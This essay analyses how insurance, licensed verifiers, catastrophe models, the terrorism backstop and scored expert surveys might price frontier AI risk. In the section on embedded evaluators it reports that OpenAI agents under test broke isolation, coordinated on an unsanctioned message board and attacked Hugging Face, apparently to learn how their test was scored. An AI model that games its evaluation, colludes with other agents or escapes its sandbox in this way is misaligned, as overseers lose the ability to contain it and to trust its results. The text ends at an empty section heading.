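Cyber insurance began with small, narrow policies in the late 1990s and took about twenty years to become a mainstream product. Daniel Schwarcz of the University of Minnesota and Josephine Wolff of Tufts University studied that history for lessons about AI. According to Allen's summary of their 2025 study, insurers competed on price and breadth of cover instead of pressing customers to improve their security. They set shallow requirements, enforced them unevenly, and may have helped finance criminals by reimbursing ransoms. Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that liability insurers will price AI cover in ways that make developers safer.

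Trout replied to them in January 2026 that cyber insurers now scan customers' systems continuously and have come to agree on requiring certain controls, such as a second proof of identity at login. He also argued that crude prices can help. If a premium rises with a company's size and how widely it deploys its models, the company pays more for taking more risk, even if the insurer can't judge how careful it is. That might be a reason for a backstop to charge developers by usage, though this would not separate a careful developer from a reckless one of the same size.

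According to the coalition report, the best quarter of the 20 largest cyber insurance groups paid out a much smaller share of their premiums in claims than the worst quarter. The gap grew from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020, when ransomware attacks surged. Trout and colleagues take this as a sign that careful underwriting reduces losses. But the comparison sorts insurers by their results, so the best quarter will include some that were lucky, and the gap between lucky and unlucky insurers would widen in a bad year anyway. The evidence would be stronger if the same insurers stayed at the top every year.

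They also cite a German survey in which cyber losses rose by about 70% over four years at insured businesses, against 250% across the economy. Insurance may not explain the difference, because businesses that buy it may have been more careful to begin with.

Both sides want rules that require more disclosure. Trout describes cases in which lawyers supplied by an insurer stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the customer, because a written report could become evidence of negligence. This saved the insurer money, but it meant nobody learned how to prevent the next attack. He thinks only disclosure rules and clearer liability can fix this. Schwarcz and Wolff want regulators to require standardized data on AI incidents.

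The law professors Abraham and Sharkey base their more optimistic forecast, that a dedicated AI insurance market will appear, on the same history. Recent events partly support this forecast. The insurer CFC added explicit AI cover to seven product lines in June 2026, and CFC, AIUC and the insurer Coalition all entered the market without government help.

Other insurers are instead excluding generative AI from their policies. Bloomberg Law cites a review that found 2,369 such exclusions in state filings for general liability policies by mid-2026. Older policies may not cover AI claims either. In February 2026 a Delaware judge ruled that more than 20 of Meta's insurers had no duty to defend it against thousands of claims over social media addiction. Those claims weren't about AI, but they show that a company may not discover it lacks cover until it needs it.

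Abraham and Sharkey could be right that a market will appear, and Schwarcz and Wolff could also be right that it won't make anyone much safer. A government deciding whether to rely on insurers' judgment should care more about the second prediction, because it might learn very little about which developers take the most care, even from a large, profitable market.

### Licensed verifiers

Trout and colleagues complain that private auditors have little to lose when they are wrong. By some estimates, more than 500 firms in Britain sell assurance about AI systems, and few if any are certified by the national accreditation body. Insurers would lose money if they misjudged the risk. Fathom, the nonprofit behind the idea of independent verification organizations, would have the state license the assessors instead. Fathom sponsored Allen's paper, and one of its staff members co-wrote the coalition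 report.

Washington's versions would have verifiers check frontier developers. The states have mostly been concerned with particular uses of AI:

| State | Who licenses the assessors | What a favorable assessment brings | Status in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut | Department of Consumer Protection, up to five | Defined weight as evidence in civil lawsuits | Law; pilot starts July 1, 2027 |
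| Ohio (House Bill 628) | Attorney general | A legal presumption against liability | In committee |
| California (Senate Bill 813) | The state | Protection from some liability | Pending |
| Illinois and New York | Nobody | Nothing | Laws requiring outside audits of frontier developers |

In Connecticut's pilot, the state decides what harm the verifiers should prevent. The verifiers then write the technical criteria and check AI systems against them. Companies take part only if they want the legal benefit. The University of Connecticut will evaluate the pilot and recommend whether to make it permanent.

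Ohio's bill offers companies much more protection. If a verified system causes a kind of harm that the verifier checked for, the court presumes that the company isn't liable. A victim can overcome that presumption only with clear and convincing evidence that the company committed intentional misconduct, lied to the verifier, or hid serious risks found later.

A presumption like that would cut an insurer's expected payouts without making the system any safer. In the cyberattack example used for the safety institutes, the high estimate for the government's layer was $48 million a year, assuming the developer was certain to be legally responsible. If verification reduced the chance of legal responsibility to 25%, the expected cost would drop to $12 million, but an attack would be just as likely and victims would bear the difference. If the government promised to pay victims regardless of fault,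 its cost wouldn't fall. Trout and colleagues, who support clearer liability, warn against replacing liability insurance with blanket immunity for certified companies.

AB 1405, a companion to the California bill, would set up a system for enrolling and overseeing AI auditors. Allen thinks California's elected insurance commissioner could do more than any audit requirement by encouraging insurers to charge certified companies less. That could work for the business policies insurers already sell. For the backstop, someone would still have to show that certified developers have fewer or smaller disasters, and there have been no disasters to compare.

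### The comparison with credit rating agencies

Before the financial crisis of 2007–08, companies issuing bonds chose and paid the agencies that rated them, and could shop around for a generous rating. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, expects the same problem with verifiers whom AI developers choose and pay. He would rather rely on insurers with their own capital at stake. He is listed among the coalition report's 37 authors.

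Allen replies that nobody supervised the rating agencies, whereas verifiers would need a public license, which the state could use to enforce their independence. He says the Connecticut and Ohio measures bar a verifier's staff from owning shares in the companies they check or working for them. Ohio would also cancel the legal benefit if a company had misled its verifier. An insurer that relied on a verifier's report would still risk its own money on the policy.

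The license is the strongest part of the reply, since a verifier that lost it would lose its business. But a ban on owning developers' shares or taking jobs with them doesn't remove the incentive Weil describes, which comes from the fee. If five verifiers competed for five frontier developers, a verifier that lost one client could lose all its frontier work. A licensing office would also have trouble spotting mild leniency, because it would need to know what a stricter verifier would have found.

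The insurer's own stake also gives it little reason to check the verifier's work at current policy limits. On a $50 million policy, raising the yearly chance of a total loss from one in a thousand to one in a hundred adds $450,000 a year to the expected loss, so an insurer might reasonably accept the verifier's report and not pay for expensive tests of its own. The government, with billions at stake above the insurer's limit, would then be relying on a check that nobody had a strong reason to repeat.

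Weil's objection would be much weaker if the government assigned a verifier to each developer and paid it from a fund to which all developers contribute. The government could also rotate the verifiers, as some states and federal agencies take turns examining banks. Developers would still bear the cost, but they couldn't switch verifiers.

### Evaluators inside the developers

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* for outside evaluators to work inside AI developers. Anthropic committed to this, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators on site could see models before release, which matters because the models that broke into Hugging Face in July were still being tested.

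The embedded evaluators resemble the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's resident inspectors, except that the commission appoints its own inspectors and operators can't send them away. The developers made their pledges voluntarily and could withdraw them. An insurer or a government would get more from the evaluators if it had a say in choosing them and a right to read their reports.

That right would have a drawback. The White House adviser David Sacks has suggested that insurers could help enforce a voluntary industry agreement on controls. He said an insurer could, in some circumstances, deny executives cover for personal liability because of a safety problem reported internally. That would give executives a good reason to avoid putting problems in writing and to steer an embedded evaluator away from them.

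The inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in shows what skilled outsiders can find out. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to work out how the models' test was scored, whereas early accounts held that the models were after the answers.

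An underwriter would learn from the message board that the 1,200 agents were not separate risks. Treating them as separate would be the same mistake as assuming that thousands of companies using one model will have unrelated losses. The findings don't give the odds of a worse accident, but they identify a specific failure that other developers can look for.

Good investigators also need the records. Hugging Face, the victim, asked OpenAI for a full log of what the agents had done, but OpenAI had not agreed when Allen wrote his paper in August. A government offering a backstop should make access to such logs a condition of cover, because a developer's lawyers will have strong reasons to advise against sharing them after an accident.

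## Catastrophe models and the government's checks on them

METR's investigation explained how one AI accident happened. A government pricing a backstop would also need to know how often worse accidents might happen and what they would cost. For hurricanes and earthquakes, insurers get those estimates from catastrophe models, software that simulates thousands of possible disasters. Florida has spent three decades checking the hurricane models that insurers use to set home insurance prices. The federal terrorism insurance program instead has insurers estimate the cost of an imaginary attack, but not its likelihood.

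### From simulated storms to a price

A hurricane model starts with a set of simulated storms, each with a path, wind speeds along it and a yearly probability. Modelers derive these from the historical record and the physics of storms. The model also needs a list of the insured buildings, called the exposure, with their locations, construction and value. Damage functions, which engineers fit to past claims and tests, convert wind speed into the share of a building's value lost. Finally, the model applies the terms of each policy. If a storm causes damage equal to 15% of the value of a house insured for $400,000, the loss is $60,000, and the insurer pays $52,000 after a 2% deductible of $8,000.

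The software repeats this for every building and every storm, then adds up the losses in each simulated year. In a run of 10,000 years, the loss in the hundredth-worst year is the 1-in-100-year loss. Losses have about a 1% chance of reaching that amount in any one year. Plotting the loss at each probability gives an exceedance curve. The average annual loss over all 10,000 years is the pure premium.

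A model of AI accidents could have the same structure. Suppose frontier AI could cause only three kinds of accident, with these invented figures for the whole industry:

| Accident | Yearly chance | Loss | Expected yearly loss | Expected yearly loss if the largest accident is ten times as likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 1% | $5 billion | $50 million | $50 million |
| Severe | 0.2% | $40 billion | $80 million | $80 million |
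| Extreme | 0.05% | $300 billion | $150 million | $1.5 billion |
| Pure premium | | | $280 million | $1.63 billion |

Changing a single number from one in 2,000 to one in 200 raises the pure premium almost sixfold. Better records of moderate accidents would do little to show which number is right.

Private insurers would hardly notice the change. Suppose again that they pay the first $500 million, the developers pay up to $20 billion and the government pays the rest:

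| Payer | Expected yearly loss | Expected yearly loss if the extreme accident is ten times as likely |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurers | $6.3 million | $8.5 million |
| Developers | $94 million | $182 million |
| Government | $180 million | $1.44 billion |

The insurers' expected loss rises by about a third, while the government's becomes eight times as large. Insurers are the modelers' main customers, but they would have little reason to pay for a better estimate of the probability that matters most to taxpayers.

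The usual summary figures can also hide the problem. In this example the 1-in-100-year loss is $5 billion whichever chance is right, but the 1-in-250-year loss is either $5 billion or $300 billion, depending on which is right. A government would do better to ask for the whole loss curve than for the 1-in-100 or 1-in-250-year loss that Trout and colleagues want AI scenarios to come with.

### Hurricane Andrew and Florida's commission

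Until the early 1990s, most insurers priced hurricane cover from their own claims over the previous few decades, when few severe storms had hit Florida. Hurricane Andrew came ashore south of Miami in August 1992 and cost insurers about $15 billion, and about a dozen of them failed. Within hours of landfall, Karen Clark, the founder of a small catastrophe modeling firm called AIR, told clients that losses could exceed $13 billion, which many of them thought far too high. Insurers soon started buying models in earnest. AIR is now part of Verisk, and its main rival, RMS, is part of Moody's.

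One good forecast is weak evidence that a method works, and later forecasts had mixed results. The vendors' first estimates for Hurricane Katrina in 2005 were well below the final insured loss of about $41 billion, partly because their models made little allowance for broken levees. But by then the vendors had hundreds of thousands of claims to use in improving their models, and they could correct the mistake.

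Once insurers began using the models to justify higher prices, regulators had to judge rate increases that depended on secret software. In 1995 Florida's legislature created the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology to review the models. Its members include actuaries, a statistician, a meteorologist, a structural engineer and the state's insurance consumer advocate. A vendor that wants its model accepted sends the commission a long public description. A team of outside specialists then visits the vendor's offices, where it can read the code and the proprietary data. Members vote on whether the model meets each of the commission's standards, and they discuss trade secrets in closed session.

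Some of the standards test the models against history, for example by requiring that simulated storms reach each part of the coast about as often as real ones have. Others, such as the requirement that expected losses fall when the deductible rises, test a model's logic and don't need any data. Vendors must also publish results for the same sets of buildings, so anyone can see how far the models differ. The state paid for a public model, which Florida International University runs, and the commission first accepted it in 2007.

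These rules mattered in 2006, when RMS replaced the long-run average frequency of hurricanes with a five-year forecast based on the views of a small panel of scientists. This raised expected insured losses by about 40% across Florida, the Gulf Coast and the Southeast. The commission holds vendors to the historical record, so insurers couldn't use the forecast to justify their prices for Florida homes. Reinsurers, whose prices the state doesn't control, could still use it. No major hurricane then made landfall in the United States until 2017. That may have been luck, but homeowners would have paid higher premiums for an increase in hurricanes that didn't happen.

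A commission for AI models could copy much of this. Its specialists could read the code, require every vendor to price the same imaginary developers, and test whether the prices are logical. For instance, the price should never fall when a developer removes a safeguard or when more hospitals start to depend on its model. The commission couldn't copy the test against history that stopped the five-year forecast.

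### How far cyber models disagree

Cyber models are a closer comparison for AI risk, since they also deal with a young technology and thinking opponents. They use maps of which companies depend on which cloud providers and software, rather than data on buildings. Vendors compile these maps partly by scanning companies' systems from outside. Past incidents help modelers estimate how often ordinary attacks happen. For the worst attacks, modelers write scenarios and use their judgment to estimate how often each would happen.

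The U.S. Department of the Treasury has tried a cyber model itself. Its *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026) describes an artificial portfolio built from the data of 61 insurers, with about two million cyber policies and $4.17 billion in premiums. Treasury staff simulated a ransomware worm that spreads through a common operating system. The average yearly loss was only $239 million. The loss was zero at the 1-in-50-year level, $3.3 billion at 1 in 100, and $49.2 billion at 1 in 1,000.

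The last figure is uncertain because it depends on roughly the ten worst of the staff's 10,000 simulations. The staff's real-life example of a similar attack is the 2017 WannaCry worm, which cost insurers an estimated $60 million. Insurers sell far more cyber cover now, but the model is still extrapolating to a loss about 800 times as large. The staff also left out policy exclusions and reinsurance, so the figure is more useful for judging whether the federal program could owe money than for pricing the program.

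Vendors' estimates differ even more than one model's loss curve would suggest. In 2023 the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter compared leading vendors' models of the worldwide cyber insurance market and found that their estimates of a 1-in-200-year loss ranged from about $16 billion to $33 billion. Estimates can be almost as uncertain after an event, even when people know what failed and when. After a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers in July 2024, the modeling firm CyberCube estimated insured losses at $400 million to $1.5 billion. Its competitor Parametrix estimated $540 million to $1.08 billion for the largest American companies alone.

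A twofold disagreement about the size of a loss would be tolerable for an AI backstop. In the three-accident example, the problem was a tenfold disagreement about the chance of a loss. Even vendors who agree on that chance may share the same assumptions.

### What modelers offer for AI

No vendor appears to sell a model that estimates the probability of catastrophes caused by frontier AI. Trout and colleagues, including Derek Blum of Moody's Analytics, wrote in July 2026 that much of the necessary infrastructure had yet to be built, and urged Moody's, Verisk and CoreLogic to start. According to Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026), Moody's is developing a tool for the Treasury's terrorism exercise that sorts losses into the required categories. Verisk's best-known AI product for insurers, available since January, is standard wording that excludes generative AI from general liability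 policies. CyberCube and its rivals model cloud outages and malware, and could add an AI provider as another company on which thousands of others depend.

That addition would cover only part of the risk. Homeland Security Newswire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks* summarizes a study by Martin Eling of the University of St. Gallen, who notes that AI can cause losses without an attack, for example through inaccurate predictions or weak oversight. He recommends that insurers price from scenarios and keep their limits low. Trout and colleagues add triggers that a map of software suppliers would miss. One court ruling could raise every developer's expected claims at once, and large numbers of AI agents could set off one another's mistakes, as trading programs have in stock market crashes. They expect that no more than fifty people in the world study such interactions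 between agents full-time.

The exposure data are missing as well. Nobody systematically tracks what share of AI agents rely on the same few model providers, or how much traffic passes between agents. Modeling losses without those numbers is like forecasting hurricane damage without knowing where the houses are. Some of the unknowns would lower the estimate. For example, most companies that build on AI models keep a backup from another provider, so a failure at one wouldn't stop all of its customers.

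Investors who distrust a model can charge more. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes that developers sell catastrophe bonds that pay out after a defined AI disaster. It assumes an expected loss of 2% a year, a figure that doesn't come from a model, and says investors would want another four to six times that on top because they demand more for risks that models capture poorly. Five developers paying $10 million each would then get $350 million to $500 million of cover. The price would also compensate buyers for losing money on the bonds just as their technology shares fell. A government using the price to estimate the chance of a disaster would have to separate out that compensation.

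### A backstop without a price

The terrorism program began in 2002, after the September 11 attacks led insurers to exclude terrorism from commercial policies. It requires insurers to offer terrorism coverage. If the Treasury secretary certifies an act of terrorism and insured losses exceed $200 million, each insurer pays a deductible equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums in the covered lines of business. The government pays 80% of the insurer's losses above that. An insurer with $5 billion in those premiums and $3 billion in losses would pay the first $1 billion and another $400 million, and the government would pay $1.6 billion. The program pays nothing toward losses above $100 billion a year.

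Insurers collected about $64 billion for terrorism cover between 2003 and 2025, excluding companies' own captive insurers. The government charged them nothing for its share of the risk. It would later be repaid through surcharges on commercial customers, whether or not they had bought terrorism cover. If the insurers' own payments came to less than $58.7 billion in 2026, the Treasury would have to collect 140% of whatever it owed within that limit. Above that amount, the secretary could choose whether to recover the money. Taxpayers are therefore most certain to be repaid after smaller disasters, whereas an AI backstop would exist for larger ones.

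Representative Mike Flood, who sponsored the House bill to renew the terrorism insurance program, said there had never been a claim (Legal Newsline, *House passes bill for insurers against acts of terrorism*, 2026). The House passed his bill by 373 to 15 in June. The Senate passed its own seven-year extension in late September, but the two versions set different thresholds (Rosanes, *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution*, 2026). Without a new law, the program ends on December 31, 2027.

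The law covers acts by individuals who are trying to coerce the public or influence the government, so an AI accident would often fall outside it. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had no such aim and were not individuals in any ordinary legal sense. The American Academy of Actuaries (2026) warns that even when people are responsible, officials may take a long time to identify who carried out a cyberattack. The Academy wants a standard for such attacks that doesn't require identifying the attackers, and an AI backstop would need one for the same reason.

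### The Ashburn exercise

Each year the Treasury also makes insurers estimate their losses from a hypothetical attack. The scenario in the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Terrorism Risk Insurance Program 2026 Data Call* (2026) takes place at 11 a.m. on June 10, 2025. Terrorists seize a fully fueled cargo jet leaving Dulles airport and blow it up 70 meters above Ashburn, Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centers. The blast damages everything within 500 meters, including eleven data centers and a substation. At the same moment, malware disables a large cloud provider across the country. The provider restores a quarter of its service after 18 hours, half after 36 hours, three-quarters after three days and all of it after a week.

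The form gives insurers the share of buildings destroyed and workers killed at each distance. Insurers go through their policies, add up what they would owe and divide the total among customers (through their deductibles), themselves, their reinsurers and the government. The form takes about 90 hours to complete.

The insurers' answers add up to a loss of about $14.6 billion, nearly nine-tenths of it from cyber policies. The government would pay about $4.8 billion and later have to collect some $6.8 billion in surcharges. Captive insurers would receive about 46% of the federal money, although they earn only 5% of the premiums in the program, because their small premiums give them small deductibles. If AI developers insured themselves through captives, a backstop on the same terms could start paying after relatively small losses, since a captive with $100 million in premiums would have a deductible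 of only $20 million.

The total probably combines failures at several cloud providers and exceeds the loss from any single one, because each insurer had to assume that the failed provider was whichever one would cost it most. The instructions also told insurers to leave out legal liability, because the Treasury thinks it too hard to predict what victims would claim after a third party's attack. The Treasury has asked about liability only once, in 2020. A frontier developer would buy a backstop mostly to cover its liability to others, so an exercise for AI would have to include liability despite that difficulty.

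### A yearly scenario for AI

Carpenter and colleagues propose a similar exercise for AI catastrophes. A federal office would publish a detailed scenario each year, and insurers would have to estimate the losses. The existing program spends only $4 million to $7 million a year. Carpenter and colleagues expect that even rough estimates would show officials which weaknesses cause the largest losses and give insurers regular practice at thinking about events that have never happened. War games about AI already exist, but they don't normally include loss estimates by actuaries.

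Trout and colleagues suggest a smaller step, in which the Treasury would choose an attack by terrorists using AI as one of its ordinary scenarios. That would probably need no new law and could happen as early as the next data call.

The essay acknowledges that a scenario's precision is also a weakness, because an AI disaster might spread across the world and set off others. It argues that the damage would still often resemble damage that insurers already know how to cost. A pandemic, for instance, fills hospitals in much the same way whether or not someone used a model to design the virus. The essay also notes that terrorism seemed uninsurable in late 2001, and that any policy for frontier AI will have to grow with the technology. The first reply is the strongest. The comparison with 2001 is weaker, since today's market for terrorism cover depends on a federal promise that has not yet been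 tested.

They also expect underwriting to play down the least plausible catastrophes. The present exercise can't do that, because it asks insurers to estimate an attack's cost but not its probability. *Dark Speculation* (2025), a theoretical paper on the same idea, comes closer. It describes a process in which an agency writes a specific story of a catastrophe, experienced underwriters estimate its probability and cost, and the agency publishes a revised estimate. Those estimates would be enough to calculate a pure premium, but only for that one story. The exact Ashburn attack will almost certainly never happen. To price the risk, someone would have to estimate the chance of every attack of that general kind, and at one scenario a year, it would take decades to build a curve of losses and their probabilities.

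Insurers' answers would also depend on what their policies cover. Many now exclude generative AI, so an insurer asked to estimate its losses from an AI catastrophe under its current policies could truthfully answer zero. The Treasury avoided this problem with Ashburn by telling insurers to assume that one common exclusion didn't apply. An AI exercise would need to give every insurer the same hypothetical policy to price, or ask them to estimate the total economic loss.

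Carpenter and colleagues put insurers' response rate at 90% or more and say that Treasury checks its catastrophe estimates against those of the states. In 2026 at least 99.7% of larger domestic insurers, measured by premiums, sent in their data, but the figure for small insurers may have been as low as 74%, and small insurers don't have to estimate what the scenario would cost. But the comparison with state data that Treasury describes is of premiums. Matching premium totals shows that insurers report their sales consistently, but it is weak evidence that they can estimate the cost of a disaster.

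### Who pays the modelers, and who can check them

Vendors of hurricane models sell both to reinsurers, which benefit from high estimates that support their prices, and to ordinary insurers, which may prefer low estimates that let them hold less capital. These opposing interests give vendors some reason to estimate accurately. A backstop would remove much of that balance for the largest losses, so the government would have to hire the modelers itself for the losses it covers.

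The government would also have few firms to choose from. If most insurers rely on two or three models, an error in one can make many insurers misjudge the same risk. The firms also do several jobs. Verisk, for example, sells catastrophe models and writes standard policy wording, and its subsidiary Insurance Services Office gathered the Treasury's data from 2024 to 2026. The Treasury receives only aggregated or anonymized results, which protects insurers' secrets but makes it hard for officials to question a strange result. In AI, the same group could end up writing the policy exclusions and modeling the losses that those exclusions leave to the government.

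The terrorism program is also open to capture, though less obviously. The Treasury both runs it and writes the official report on whether it works. Its advisory committee on sharing terrorism risk consists of insurance industry representatives, and most of the 18 comments it received for the 2026 report came from insurers, brokers and businesses that benefit from the program. The report's favorable conclusion may well be right, since terrorism cover is cheap and widely available. But none of these groups would gain from asking whether the government should charge for the backstop.

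Florida's public model is the most useful precedent for addressing both secrecy and dependence on a few vendors. A federally funded model of AI risk would give officials something to compare with vendors' results, and outside researchers could look for its mistakes. It could be housed at a research center on modeling terrorism and catastrophic cyber risk. The Treasury and the National Science Foundation invited universities to propose one in 2024, but both candidate centers were still in the planning phase in June 2026. The model's builders would still have to ask AI experts for their opinions on the yearly chance of the $300 billion accident.

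## Setting premiums from surveys of experts

In 2024, Trout proposed that the government insure developers directly and base each developer's fee on a survey of experts about the odds of disaster, instead of having modelers consult the experts. Those surveyed would include the developers' own staff. Trout was an independent researcher at the time and did not yet work for an AI insurer.

### The proposed fee

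Any company that trained a model with more than a set amount of effective compute would have to join and pay a fee for each training run. Effective compute is the number of calculations used in training, multiplied by a factor for how efficient the algorithms are. A government agency, perhaps the Department of Homeland Security, would estimate the harm from each kind of disaster, and the experts would estimate its probability. In its simplest form, the fee would be the probability times the harm, added up over all kinds of disaster, much like a pure premium.

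The survey would run about once a year, and the fee scale would stay fixed between surveys. A developer that skipped a survey couldn't train a new frontier model until the next survey.

Trout thinks an agency working alone would struggle to learn what the companies know, and that a survey would cost less than inspections. A developer could also reveal that its next model was dangerous by giving a high estimate of the risk, without handing over the technical details, which is an advantage because test reports are so sensitive.

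Trout would spend some of the money on safety research, through a formula called quadratic funding. Developers would contribute to the projects they wanted, and each project would receive the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions. If five developers each gave $1 million, the project would get $25 million, but $5 million from one developer would attract no public money. Trout accepts that the government would have to stop companies from backing one another's projects just to collect the public money.

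Trout criticizes the size-based nuclear fee for giving operators no reason to be careful once they had built the plant. His own sample question, about how likely a disaster is "for an AI trained on compute x," has a similar weakness, because it would give a careful developer and a careless one the same price. The survey could cover each developer by name, and Trout does mention individual fees, but outside experts would then be judging safeguards they had never seen.

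### Paying for honesty when nobody can check

A government can usually pay forecasters for accuracy once the outcome is known. That fails for catastrophes, as Lehmann (2024) explains in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*. If a company asks an employee for the chance that it will go bankrupt next quarter, and pays her afterwards for accuracy, she should say zero, because if she is wrong the company won't be there to pay her.

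Trout's solution is the Bayesian truth serum, a scoring rule that Drazen Prelec of MIT published in 2004. Each expert picks one answer from a list and predicts what percentage of the other experts will pick each answer. The rule gives high scores to answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted:

score = ln(x̄ₖ / ȳₖ) + α × Σⱼ x̄ⱼ ln(yⱼ / x̄ⱼ)

Here *k* is the answer the expert chose, x̄ₖ is the share of all the experts who chose it, and ln is the natural logarithm. ȳₖ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share, which is the *n*th root of the *n* predictions multiplied together. The second part of the formula scores the expert's own predictions. It sums x̄ⱼ ln(yⱼ/x̄ⱼ) over every answer *j*, where x̄ⱼ is the share of experts who chose *j* and yⱼ is the expert's prediction of that share. The sum is zero for a perfect forecast and negative otherwise. The organizer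 chooses α, a positive number that sets how much the predictions count.

Suppose the survey asks for the yearly chance of the $30 billion accident:

| Answer | Share who chose it | Predicted share (geometric mean) | First part of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1 in 100 | 40% | 25% | ln(0.40/0.25) ≈ 0.47 |
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 35% | 35% | 0 |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 25% | 38% | ln(0.25/0.38) ≈ −0.42 |

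If α is 1, an expert who chose the top answer and predicted shares of 30%, 35% and 35% would lose 0.03 for her predictions and have a total score of 0.44.

This rewards honesty because people treat their own opinion as evidence about what others think. Suppose the only answers are "high" and "low." Experts who privately think the risk is high expect 60% of the panel to say "high," while those who think it is low expect only 30% to say so. An expert in the first group believes that the second group's predictions will pull the average below the true figure, so "high" will be more common than the panel predicted. She therefore expects "high" to score about 0.28 and "low" about −0.22. The same reasoning leads an expert who thinks the risk is low to say "low."

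### What the proof assumes

Prelec proved that an expert who expects the others to be honest does best by being honest too. The proof assumes that everyone starts with the same beliefs, that people with the same opinion make the same predictions, and that the panel is so large that no single answer matters. Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, concede that no real survey is likely to meet these conditions.

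The proof also assumes that respondents care only about their scores, which is its least realistic assumption for AI. A developer's employee wants a low fee, and an expert who would like to stop frontier AI may want one that nobody can afford. Lehmann notes that cases where advisers care about the final decision need different rules.

The rule also rewards honesty less when people already know how the others will answer. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026), a paper that applies the rule to training language models, lists this among the limits Prelec identified. Trout would therefore bar participants from polling experts just before the official survey. But researchers already publish surveys of AI experts, and after the first year anyone could use the fees to work out roughly how the panel had voted.

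In a small panel, lying can have a higher expected score than answering honestly. *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations* (Witkowski and Parkes, 2014) gives an example with three respondents in which an honest answer has an expected score of −0.45 and a lie has one of 0.30. The number of people needed to prevent this depends on what the respondents believed beforehand, which the organizer doesn't know. Weaver and Prelec found that scores changed little as their samples grew from ten people to more than thirty, so a panel of fifty might be large enough. Witkowski and Parkes designed a version of the truth serum that works with three or more people, but only for yes-or-no questions. An agency could use it by asking whether the chance is above one in 1,000, then above one in 100, and so on.

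A respondent who predicts that nobody will choose an answer can break the original formula, because a single zero makes the geometric mean zero and the answer's score infinite. Organizers can prevent this by requiring every prediction to be at least 1%.

Even if all the assumptions held, the rule would reward experts for saying what they think, whether or not they are right. If most of the field shares a mistaken belief, the survey results will reflect that mistake.

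### The experiments

Weaver and Prelec asked 133 people whether they recognized 72 names and terms, a third of which were made up. People in an ordinary survey claimed to recognize 20% of the fakes. A second group, paid 10 cents for each item they said they recognized, claimed 42%. The researchers told a third group that a scoring method rewarded honesty and that the top third of scorers would get $25. This group claimed 14% of the fakes, even when they could also earn the 10 cents.

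This shows that a promise to reward honesty can outweigh an incentive to lie, at least when lying pays less than the promised reward. The researchers deliberately set the amounts that way. Claiming to recognize everything would have earned a typical participant $4.17 more, while the chance at the bonus was worth $8.33.

Participants didn't know the formula, and Lehmann argues that most such studies test whether people believe the researcher's assurance. He compares this to convincing people that they are attached to a lie detector. In a later experiment, Weaver and Prelec gave 27 people no explanation and only showed them what each answer earned, and they claimed fewer fakes as the survey went on. This is better evidence for the formula itself, but the sample was tiny. Developers facing large fees would hire someone to study the formula, so an assurance would not work on them for long.

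In *Taking A Closer Look At The Bayesian Truth Serum*, Schoenegger and Verheyen tried to repeat an earlier finding that the rule changes people's answers. Among 706 participants in four groups, those scored by the rule did not answer any of the seven questions significantly differently from those on ordinary pay. The questions covered topics such as free will and torture, on which participants had no obvious reason to lie, so we can't learn much about developers from the result.

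The psychologists surveyed in *Measuring the prevalence of questionable research practices with incentives for truth telling* (John, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2012) may be the closest match to a developer's employees. More than 2,000 took part anonymously. Those with an incentive to be truthful admitted to more questionable practices, and the difference was larger for practices that were harder to defend. But they were reporting their own past conduct, which is much easier than estimating the chance of something that has never happened.

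Trout says the available studies fit the theory, though he wants more of them. Later the same year, Lehmann reviewed more than 25 rules of this kind, found the evidence sparse and generally weak, and concluded that he couldn't yet recommend them for policy. Lehmann's judgment seems the safer basis for a program that could charge billions of dollars.

A simpler method may work better: a government could pay two panels of independent forecasters to predict each other's median. This is easy to explain and yields a probability directly. In a 2021 experiment that Lehmann describes, Ezra Karger and colleagues paid some participants for predicting what a group of skilled forecasters would say. These participants were about as accurate as people paid for predicting the actual outcome, and more accurate than people paid a flat fee. But with this method, an expert who knows something unusual has little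 reason to reveal it, because the other panel probably doesn't know it. Trout wanted to survey developers to get that kind of information.

### A bonus large enough to matter

Suppose the fee depends on the average answer of fifty experts, one of whom works for a developer. She thinks the yearly chance of the $30 billion accident is one in 100 but reports one in 1,000. The average falls by 0.018 percentage points, which cuts her employer's fee for the government's $10 billion layer by $1.8 million a year.

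In the high-or-low example, honesty scored half a point more than lying. To outweigh the company's saving from a lie, the government would have to pay more than $3.6 million per point. At that rate, an independent professor who scored −0.42 would owe $1.5 million, so few professors would volunteer. The government could waive the losses, but it would then have to fund the winners' payments itself. The bonus would also go to the employee while the saving went to her company, which could make up what she lost by lying or send only loyal staff to take the survey.

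Trout suggests "dramatically" larger payments or ignoring a developer's answers when setting its own fee. Under the second plan, developers could still agree to report low risks for one another. Trout expects such a pact to break down because each would gain by raising its rivals' fees, but the same incentive would give developers a reason to exaggerate their rivals' risks. Five companies that answer the same survey every year could also punish anyone who broke the pact, which would make it easier to keep.

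Lehmann describes an experiment in which participants played repeatedly under a related rule and soon learned to coordinate on false reports that paid better. People paid a flat fee were more truthful. The game was much simpler than a survey on AI risk, with only two possible reports. Trout proposes fining collusion, rewarding whistleblowers and making sure that independent experts greatly outnumber developers. Having enough independent experts matters most, but well-informed experts with no ties to the companies are scarce.

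### When honest experts disagree

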